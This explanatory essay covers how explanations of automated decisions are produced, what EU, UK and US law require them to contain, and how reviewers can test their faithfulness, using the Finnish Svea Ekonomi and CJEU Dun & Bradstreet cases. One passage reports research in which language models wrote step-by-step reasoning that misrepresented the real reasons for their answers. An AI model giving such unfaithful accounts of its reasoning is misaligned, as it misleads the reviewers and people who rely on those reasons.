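# Explanations of automated decisions for human reviewers: how they are produced, what they must say and how to test them

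## What counts as an explanation, and who reviews it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, even if an official signs it. Banks use software to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift applicants, and public authorities to allocate benefits and choose whose taxes to audit. An explanation is an account of how the software reached its decision. The person concerned may want one for many reasons, but it is also legally important for the reviewer, meaning anyone with the power to check the decision and change it, such as a reconsidering official, a tribunal, a judge or a regulator. A reviewer who does not know why the software refused someone can only guess at the reason or decide the case again from scratch.

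Most of this software contains a model, which is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into an output. Developers usually fit the model to records of past cases. Each input fact, such as income or the number of missed payments, is called a feature. The output is often a score, a single number such as the estimated probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and the organisation refuses everyone whose score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. A language model takes in text and produces text, and is trained on a very large body of writing. If asked to decide a benefit claim, it can write reasons along with its answer.

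### One refused loan, three reviewers

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that when he asked for reasons, the company first replied that its decision required no justification. Its second answer, which was true but of no use to him, was that it had relied on a credit rating from a scoring service that used statistical methods.

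He went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. The man had no payment defaults on record and the company had never looked at his income, so the scoring system had used his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, based on how common poor credit records were in each group. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

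*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description of how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion, so a general description of the system does not qualify. Under this definition, an explanation should also answer at least one of three questions. It should tell the reader what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The ombudsman's findings answer all three questions, while the company's reply answered none.

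If an official inside the company had reconsidered the refusal, they would have needed this applicant's inputs, and their effect, to check whether the facts were right and whether something relevant was missing. In this case, the man's entire financial situation was missing. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, points out that people who receive the output of an inscrutable model cannot tell whether it has left out a relevant circumstance, and so cannot sensibly judge when to depart from it.

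A tribunal or judge has to decide whether the law allowed a decision to be made on the grounds that produced it. For that question, the fact that a change of gender reversed the outcome mattered more than any account of the statistics. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited the practice, backing the prohibition with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) dates the decision to 21 March 2018. The company said it would appeal but never did.

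American courts also rely on the written record when they review an agency's rules. Strandburg explains that judges often lack the expertise to redo the agency's work, so they check the record for signs that officials reasoned their way to the result. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* observes that software that shapes how officials work through decisions also shapes the record the court later reads.

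An auditor who checks thousands of cases needs the scoring rule itself and the same items of information about every decision, in a countable form. A single refusal letter, even a candid one, is poor evidence of how a lender treats men as a group. The Finnish case needed this kind of review. In a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman said that other lenders were believed to use similar scoring without assessing each applicant's solvency. FIN-FSA (2020), the Finnish financial regulator, later reminded every bank granting consumer credit of the non-discrimination rules, but its release did not include the number of applicants affected.

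Explanations of the same decision can be worded differently for different reviewers, but they must give the same grounds. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) includes sample explanations of a credit refusal for an applicant, an auditor and a developer. The applicant's version cites a missed card payment and a low income, while the auditor's cites a credit request that was too large relative to the applicant's debts. This difference is harmless in samples of tone, but it should worry a reviewer who finds it in a live case.

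### Explanation and justification

Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is acceptable. "The system gave you fewer points because you are a man" is an explanation. According to the ombudsman's summary, the company justified the decision on economic grounds, and its country manager added that a lender must be free to follow its own overall assessment. The tribunal did not dispute the explanation, but it rejected the justification. In FIN-FSA's summary, it held that the law forbids, without exception, the use of gender as a factor in a credit decision. An accurate explanation had shown that the decision was unlawful, and a better explanation would not have changed that.

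Writers disagree about how sharply to separate explanation from justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) ties explanation to the legal question of how a decision arose, and justification to the question of why it holds. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, treat an explanation as one part of a justification. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, goes further and argues from European credit law that a right to explanation must include a legal justification. On this view, borrowers who receive only formulas and weights learn nothing they can connect to their own situation.

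Górski is right that a reviewer needs both an explanation and a justification, but there is a practical reason to keep them apart. They must be checked against different evidence, the explanation against the software and the justification against the law. Somebody who knows the law but has never seen the software can write a credible justification for almost any lawful-looking outcome, and a language model can generate one with almost no effort. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that generative AI is good at reproducing the patterns of words found in past rulings on similar facts. A reviewer who mistakes the justification for the explanation learns how the decision could be defended but not what caused it.

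### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

A built-in explanation comes out of the process that makes the decision, before or together with the outcome. An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate step once the decision exists. A worked example from Tajouri and colleagues shows how easily a reader could mistake one for the other. Their applicant has an income of 900 euros a month, a stable job and two recent defaults. The score, an estimated risk of non-repayment, starts from a baseline of 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3, and the stable job takes off 0.1:

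0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

This is above the cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan.

If the bank's model simply adds up points, that line is both the decision and its explanation, and anyone can repeat the sum by hand. But Tajouri and colleagues present these figures as the product of SHAP, a method that takes a finished prediction and divides it among the features. If SHAP is run on a neural network, a model whose many internal parameters combine the features in tangled ways, the figures still add up to 0.8, although the network never performed that addition. A reviewer can't tell from the arithmetic whether it is the model's own calculation or was worked out afterwards, and has to ask how the bank produced it.

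Another after-the-fact method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model for similar applicants but may be wrong about it for others. A cruder approach trains a second program on explanations written by people, then uses it to write one for each decision.

Tajouri and colleagues expect built-in explanations to be the more accurate kind. This is plausible as a tendency, since a points list is both the calculation and its description, but it is not guaranteed.

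### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

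In one of their sample texts, Tajouri and colleagues tell the applicant that an income of 900 euros is below the required minimum of 1,200. If a bank using the points list above sent that letter, it would be unfaithful, though most readers would find it clear and sensible. The points list has no income minimum, only a total, so an applicant who raised their income to 1,200 euros might still be over the cut-off because of the two defaults.

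Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

They also argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions cannot establish it either. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model less when the highlights were only punctuation, even though the highlights would not reflect how the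 model worked.

Faithfulness therefore needs its own tests, and these are indirect. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, the results can vary with the task and the model, and the problem remains open. Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated this difficulty, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given subset of cases. They allow that it might be possible to show this for a single case, which is what a reviewer deciding that case needs, even when the method is unreliable in general.

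Whether an explanation is built into a model or produced afterwards does not determine whether it is faithful. Some neural networks compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each word of the input contributes at a given step. Because these weights are part of the model's computation, researchers for a time treated them as a built-in explanation. Later experiments cast doubt on whether they reveal what drove the output, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others in which language models wrote step-by-step reasoning that systematically misrepresented the real reason for their answers. The Finnish ombudsman's account, by contrast, was accurate even though it came from an outside investigation long after the refusal.

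### What reasons are for in law

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues ask why law demands reasons from decision-makers at all, and find four purposes:

- to make the decision better and more just, because having to write reasons slows people down and exposes weak arguments
- to facilitate due process, meaning notice, a hearing and a real chance to challenge the outcome
- to acknowledge human agency, by treating the person concerned as someone who can follow reasons and answer them
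- to enhance the decision-maker's authority, so that people accept its decisions and comply with them

They conclude that the explanations software gives to ordinary users fail at the first three purposes, or do not suit them, and do very well at the fourth. Part of their case is that lay readers struggle with a chart of feature contributions, which applies less to a regulator with technical staff. But an unfaithful explanation has much the same consequences whoever reads it.

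Unfaithful explanations harm due process most directly. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) quotes the observation that reasons let judges "replay, or reconstruct" how officials arrived at a decision. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge reconstructs something that never took place. If Svea Ekonomi had given a thin payment history as its reason, the applicant would have collected bank statements, and the discrimination might never have come to light.

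The first purpose partly fails even when explanations are faithful. Writing reasons can change a human decider's mind, but an explanation generated after a model has produced its score does not affect that score. This argument is weaker for software that must produce its grounds first and derive the outcome from them, and for the people who design a scoring rule, who might hesitate to write down that men get fewer points. Explanations can still serve the first purpose by helping reviewers correct decisions, but an unfaithful explanation leads them to correct the wrong thing. As for agency, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that machine output can respect anybody. Even if it can, inviting a person to argue against a ground that played no part in the decision does not respect them.

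*Lost in Translation* divides authority into accountability, legitimacy and guidance. An unfaithful explanation undermines accountability and gives bad guidance, as with the applicant chasing 1,200 euros. Legitimacy is the only benefit that can survive, because people may still accept the decision, which benefits the organisation that made it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite evidence that people comply more readily when a computer offers them even an empty justification.

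One objection to requiring accurate explanations from software is that human officials don't give them either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons after the event, and they recommend holding software, for now, to a standard similar to the human one. Strandburg replies that the law requires people to give reasons because their minds are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, and that it never expected an accurate report of their thoughts. This explains well why society tolerates imperfect reasons from officials, but it does not apply very well to software. Having to give reasons may change an official's decision, even if the reasons are not the whole truth. An explanation attached to a finished score does not change the score, and most of its value to a reviewer depends on whether it is accurate.

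## What European and British law requires an explanation to say

In the European Union, the main duty to explain automated decisions comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data that has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the person's data, must provide it. It was unclear how much information this required until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract.

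### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer identified only as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused her a contract costing ten euros a month because she was insufficiently creditworthy according to an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in such assessments.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. So far it had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that she could not work out from this how the company had arrived at her score, and that the company should at least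 have given proper reasons for withholding the rest.

That ruling became final, and the company still told her nothing new. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, on the ground that the company had already done enough. She then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to decide what exactly the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

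- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave CK on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answers, so the company would have to supply a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. From her own figures alone, she could not have told whether the company used the formula it had stated.

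The Vienna court had good reason to worry about this, because the information sent to CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not afford ten euros a month. The "equal weighting" described to her did not explain the refusal.

### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. It reasoned that people cannot properly comment on a decision and contest it, as Article 22(3) allows, without understanding the reasons for it. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right, since the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble.

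Paragraph 58 of the judgment requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The word "actually" matters to a reviewer because it in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. A leaflet about how credit scoring generally works does not meet this standard, and neither does an accurate account of a calculation that played no part in the refusal.

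The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 59, a controller cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step in detail. The Court drew on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which advise controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria and do not necessarily call for the full algorithm. Controllers must still explain complex systems. Paragraph 61 requires a description that lets the person understand which of their data the software used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but it is hard to see how a controller could explain the procedure it applied without covering this.

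The Court held that a complex formula alone is not enough for the person concerned. It did not hold that a controller may keep the formula from a judge, or that formulas are always unintelligible. Most applicants could follow a formula as simple as the four-entry points list in the previous section. The expert's list is still a sensible account of what a court might need to see, though it would be unsuitable as an explanation to CK.

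In paragraph 62, the Court said that the national court in a case like CK's could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible for the controller to state how far different data would have changed the result. An example of such a counterfactual statement is "you would have passed without last year's unpaid bill". The weakness of this approach is that the controller chooses which changes to mention. Svea Ekonomi might truthfully have told its Finnish applicant that he would have done better at another address, without mentioning his gender. A reviewer should therefore ask about every item of data that the software used.

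CK's right to check that the data about her are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), and it extends to data that the controller generates itself. She could therefore demand the credit profile the phone operator had relied on. If the Vienna court found that this profile differed from the one she had received, the controller also had to explain the difference. So a controller whose explanation doesn't fit the outcome cannot just replace it with a better one.

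The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the explanation was true. The Court answered indirectly. It required the controller to describe what it really did, but gave CK no automatic right to other people's scores, which the expert thought she would need to test the description. It left the authorities and courts to decide whether CK should receive them.

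### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot fix in advance the result of a balancing that must be done case by case. Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not result in a refusal to provide any information at all.

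Instead of relying on a blanket exclusion, a controller that thinks the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the competent supervisory authority or court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part.

Confidentiality rules limit the risk this poses to companies. The EU directive on trade secrets lets courts publish a redacted judgment and restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one individual from each party and the parties' lawyers. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. A trade secret may therefore limit what CK sees, but it does not entitle the company to keep the formula from the judge.

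The judgment is less helpful to other reviewers. An official who reconsiders a benefit refusal is not a court or a data protection authority, so they cannot use this route to make a software supplier give access to its model. A public body that buys such software should secure that access in the contract.

### Which decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.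 If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision without being asked. Article 15 also gives people the right to request this information, and they use that right after their application is refused.

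In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion by Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) for the Austrian social affairs ministry, this applies if another company's choice to enter into, carry out or end a contract depends on the score to a decisive degree. Before the ruling, credit agencies seemed able to use the word "solely" to avoid explaining their scores. An agency could argue that it had only produced a number, and a bank could argue that it had made the decision but did not know how the agency had calculated the number. The ruling allows a person in CK's position to demand an explanation from the agency as well as from the business that turned them away. According to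 PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a German administrative court ordered Schufa in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

Article 22 does not normally apply if an official with the training and authority to depart from the software's proposal actually examines the case. A later section covers how to tell whether the official did so or only signed the proposal.

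### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reports that this would be the second-largest GDPR penalty yet. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions.

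The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22, the prohibition on certain automated decisions, and Article 13, the duty to inform people when collecting their data. It does not list Article 15(1)(h), so the decision is weak authority on what an explanation of one driver's suspension would have to contain. PPC Land points out that the published summary does not divide the fine between the two breaches.

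Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2026), an Uber spokesperson calls the fine disproportionate and says that the company's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions. If Uber can show that people really reviewed these deactivations before they took effect, the Article 22 finding will be hard to uphold, but the Article 13 finding is a separate issue.

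In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a separate draft about the content of explanations. PPC Land reports that the draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. PPC Land describes the new version as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A controller could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

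The proposal may not survive in this form. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, revised the Commission's draft for discussion among member states, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been removed. Negotiations continued, and in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the GDPR amendments are not yet law, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

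### The AI Act's separate right, and whether it applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, pricing life and health insurance, and assessing entitlement to public benefits. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

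The deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, must then give the person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making process and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR has no exact counterpart to the requirement to explain the system's role. A benefits office, for example, would have to make clear whether a risk score decided the claim, put it in a queue for closer checks, or was merely kept on file.

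Article 86 does not contain the word "solely". Wendehorst and Dorffner say legislators deliberately made it wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, although the Schufa judgment later removed much of the need for the wider scope. They argue that Article 86 must still add something, so it should cover any use of the output that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the result. Recital 171 of the Act points to a narrower reading, under which the decision must rest mainly on the output. On either reading, a caseworker's involvement does not automatically remove the right. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will usually apply instead to fully automated decisions.

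Article 6(3) also exempts listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 does not apply if the exemption already covers the system as its provider supplies it. But they argue that a deployer who uses a high-risk system in only a minor way for a particular decision still has to explain the decision, since deployers could otherwise escape the duty whenever they liked.

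Whether anyone can rely on Article 86 today depends on an amendment from July 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections.

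Under the amended wording of Article 113, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. That is the Act's general start date, and the listed exceptions do not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended provision, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, has the same wording. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming a blanket postponement and advises checking the date for each obligation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also treats the general date as unchanged.

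A deployer who wants to resist the right to an explanation in Article 86 could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems those are, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. But Article 86 refers directly to a list in Annex III that is already published, and legislators could have added the right to the exceptions if they had wanted to postpone it.

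The other argument, based on the amended Article 111(2), is stronger. Under that provision, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision refers to the whole Regulation, with an exception only for prohibited practices, so read literally it postpones Article 86 for nearly every system now in use. A private lender that never redesigned its system might never have to give the explanation. The law firms SRD Rechtsanwälte and Cuatrecasas describe the provision in terms of the high-risk obligations, which would allow a narrower reading that does not postpone Article 86, but neither firm discusses that article.

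Deployers would be sensible to answer requests now, and claimants to cite the GDPR alongside Article 86 wherever they can. The uncertainty about whether the amendment postponed Article 86 comes partly from an accident of drafting. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree with critics who think the article belongs near Article 26, among the other duties of deployers. If Parliament had put it there, in Section 3 of Chapter III, the amendment would clearly have postponed it.

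### Credit, and decisions by EU bodies

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is the most specific of these duties. Member states had to apply their implementing laws from 20 November 2026. The article covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee takes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender itself must explain, so a reply like Svea Ekonomi's, which only pointed to a scoring service, would not satisfy the duty.

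EU institutions and agencies have a much older duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU administration to give reasons for its decisions. The EU courts have long held that the statement of reasons must show the reasoning clearly enough for the person affected to know why the body acted and for judges to review the decision. It need not cover every fact. The body should normally provide the statement with the decision, and if it gave no reasons then, it usually cannot correct the omission by giving them in court.

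The EU courts treat the adequacy of reasons as a separate question from their correctness, so a statement of reasons can be adequate and still be wrong. An agency that used a model to select cases and then wrote conventional reasons might satisfy the formal duty to give reasons, and the false reasons would come to light only if someone challenged the substance. Regulation 2018/1725 also gives people rights against EU bodies that closely match those in the GDPR, including the right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

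### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced it. Article 22B keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data. The UK has dropped the general prohibition for most other significant decisions. Uber's deactivations might therefore be lawful in the UK today if the company had the right safeguards.

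Article 22C lists those safeguards. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

"Information about the decision" is less detailed than the Court of Justice's wording, but the UK's Article 15 still gives a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Court of Justice judgments delivered since the end of 2020 do not bind UK courts, but judges may have regard to them, and CK's case is the obvious one to cite.

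More detail comes from guidance that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. *Explaining decisions made with AI* is not binding. It sets out six types of explanation:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in accessible language
- responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- data: what data the organisation used in this decision, and to train and test the model
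- fairness: what it did to avoid bias, and whether it treated the person equitably
- safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure
- impact: how it considered and monitors the effects on individuals and society

Someone reviewing a single refusal needs the rationale and the part of the data explanation that concerns the person refused. The other types are useful to an auditor, but an organisation could describe its fairness testing at length without explaining why it refused someone.

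### Whether the law needs a justification instead

Górski's criticism of explainable AI, introduced in the previous section, is part of a wider argument for what some lawyers call justifiable AI. The argument starts from how courts review human decisions. A judge asks which rule applied, what facts the official found, and whether those facts support the outcome under that rule, but does not investigate what happened in the official's brain. These lawyers argue that if this is enough for human decisions, software should have to supply the same information, and an account of its weights and probabilities is irrelevant.

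The law just described gives this argument some support. The Court of Justice did not think a complex formula would help CK, and the duty on EU bodies concerns reasoning that a judge can assess. Article 86 mentions the main elements of the decision and requires no particular technical account.

But CK's case also provides the best reply, which is that a court cannot test a justification without first knowing that it concerns the decision under review. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a careful legal justification of its equally weighted score, covering the purpose of credit checks, the relevance of each factor and the absence of discrimination. A court could have accepted every word and still learned nothing about the profiling that actually lost her the contract. Specific prohibitions raise the same problem, because nobody can check compliance with the limits on sensitive data without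 finding out which data the software used.

The weight of the reply depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. A tribunal that can retake a benefit decision under a fixed rule about income and savings can often reach the right answer without knowing how the software went wrong. A court reviewing a private lender's decision can usually decide only whether the lender's grounds were lawful, not whether the applicant deserves a loan, so it has to know what those grounds were.

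### A checklist of content

One document can usually satisfy several of these duties. The table shows where each item comes from and when a person or reviewer can insist on it.

| What the explanation should contain | Source | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the decision was automated, and its significance and expected consequences | GDPR Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects |
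| The system's role in the decision-making process, and the main elements of the decision | AI Act Article 86 | Annex III systems except critical infrastructure; start date open to argument |
| Which of the person's data the software used | CJEU, paragraph 61 | As for the first row |
| The data themselves, including any score or profile | GDPR Article 15(1) and (3); CJEU, paragraphs 63 and 64 | On request, whether or not the decision was automated |
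| The procedure and principles actually applied to those data | CJEU, paragraphs 58 and 66 | As for the first row |
| What different data would have changed the result | CJEU, paragraph 62 | One acceptable method for profiling, subject to the national court's view |
| The reason for any difference between the actual result and the one the person was told | CJEU, paragraph 65 | Where such a difference exists |
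| Concise and plain wording, with more than a complex formula | GDPR Article 12(1); CJEU, paragraph 59 | Every explanation under Article 15(1)(h) |
| Material that the controller regards as secret | CJEU, paragraphs 74 and 76 | To the supervisory authority or court, which decides what the person sees |
| The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effects on the credit decision | Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | Consumer credit, even if an employee decides |
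| Reasoning clear enough for a court to review | Treaty Article 296; Charter Article 41 | Decisions by EU bodies |
| Information about the decision | UK GDPR Article 22C | Solely automated significant decisions in the UK |
| The rationale in accessible language, and whom to contact for a human review | Information Commissioner's Office guidance | Good practice in the UK, not binding |
| How to put one's view, reach a human and contest the decision | GDPR Article 22(3); Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8); UK GDPR Article 22C | Wherever those rights exist; a person needs to know of them to use them |

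## What United States law requires an explanation to say

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. What people can demand depends on who made the decision. A federal agency must defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time. Government bodies at every level owe people due process before taking away a job or a benefit. Lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado statute will add duties for many organisations that use software in important decisions about people in that state.

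### The grounds an agency gave when it acted

During the reorganisation of a utility company in the late 1930s, its managers bought preferred stock in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange that stock for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders. It thought that court-made rules on managers' duties required this. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC's lawyers also argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the refusal, but the Court would not consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it decided. *Record Sufficiency* quotes the principle that the grounds that count are "those upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

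Congress had given the decision to the SEC, and a court that upheld it for a better reason than the SEC had given would have been making the decision itself. After the managers won, the SEC reconsidered and refused them again, this time relying on its experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947.

*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) addresses what a court can do when an agency does not adequately explain a decision. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had turned down a proposed bank in South Carolina with only a brief explanation. An appeals court wanted a trial at which a judge would consider the whole question afresh. The Supreme Court held instead that judges should review the record that existed when the Comptroller decided. If that record does not explain the decision well enough, the court can ask the agency for a fuller explanation, in written statements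 or testimony.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) limits how an agency can explain a decision after making it. In 2017 the department ended DACA, a programme that deferred deportation for people brought to the country as children. Its stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. After a judge found this explanation inadequate, a new secretary issued a memorandum that added policy reasons. The Supreme Court held that an agency in this position can either elaborate on its original reasons, without adding new ones, or make a new decision for new reasons and go through the required procedure again. The secretary had chosen to defend the old decision, so the Court disregarded the new reasons.

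### What this means for an explanation calculated later

None of these cases concerned the output of a model, so what follows is an inference from them. Suppose a federal agency refuses a grant because software scored the applicant's risk at 0.8. The applicant sues, and the agency then runs SHAP, the method that divides a score among the features, and tells the court that two missed payments contributed most. The court has to decide whether this explanation elaborates on the agency's original reason or gives a new one.

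If the agency used a simple points list, its later explanation is elaboration. The list and the applicant's data existed on the day of the refusal, and anyone who repeats the sum will get the same result. If the agency used a neural network, the answer is less clear. The network did process the missed payments at the time, but SHAP's figures depend on the analyst's choices, such as which other applicants to compare this one with. The agency would have to show that the figures are faithful to the network, and that it ran the same version of the model on the same data. Without that evidence, a judge has no good reason to treat the figures differently from an argument a lawyer thought of afterwards.

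A justification that a language model writes after the refusal is an easier case. If it contains a legal ground that played no part in the decision, that ground is a new reason, even if it is legally sound. The agency can use it only by making a new decision.

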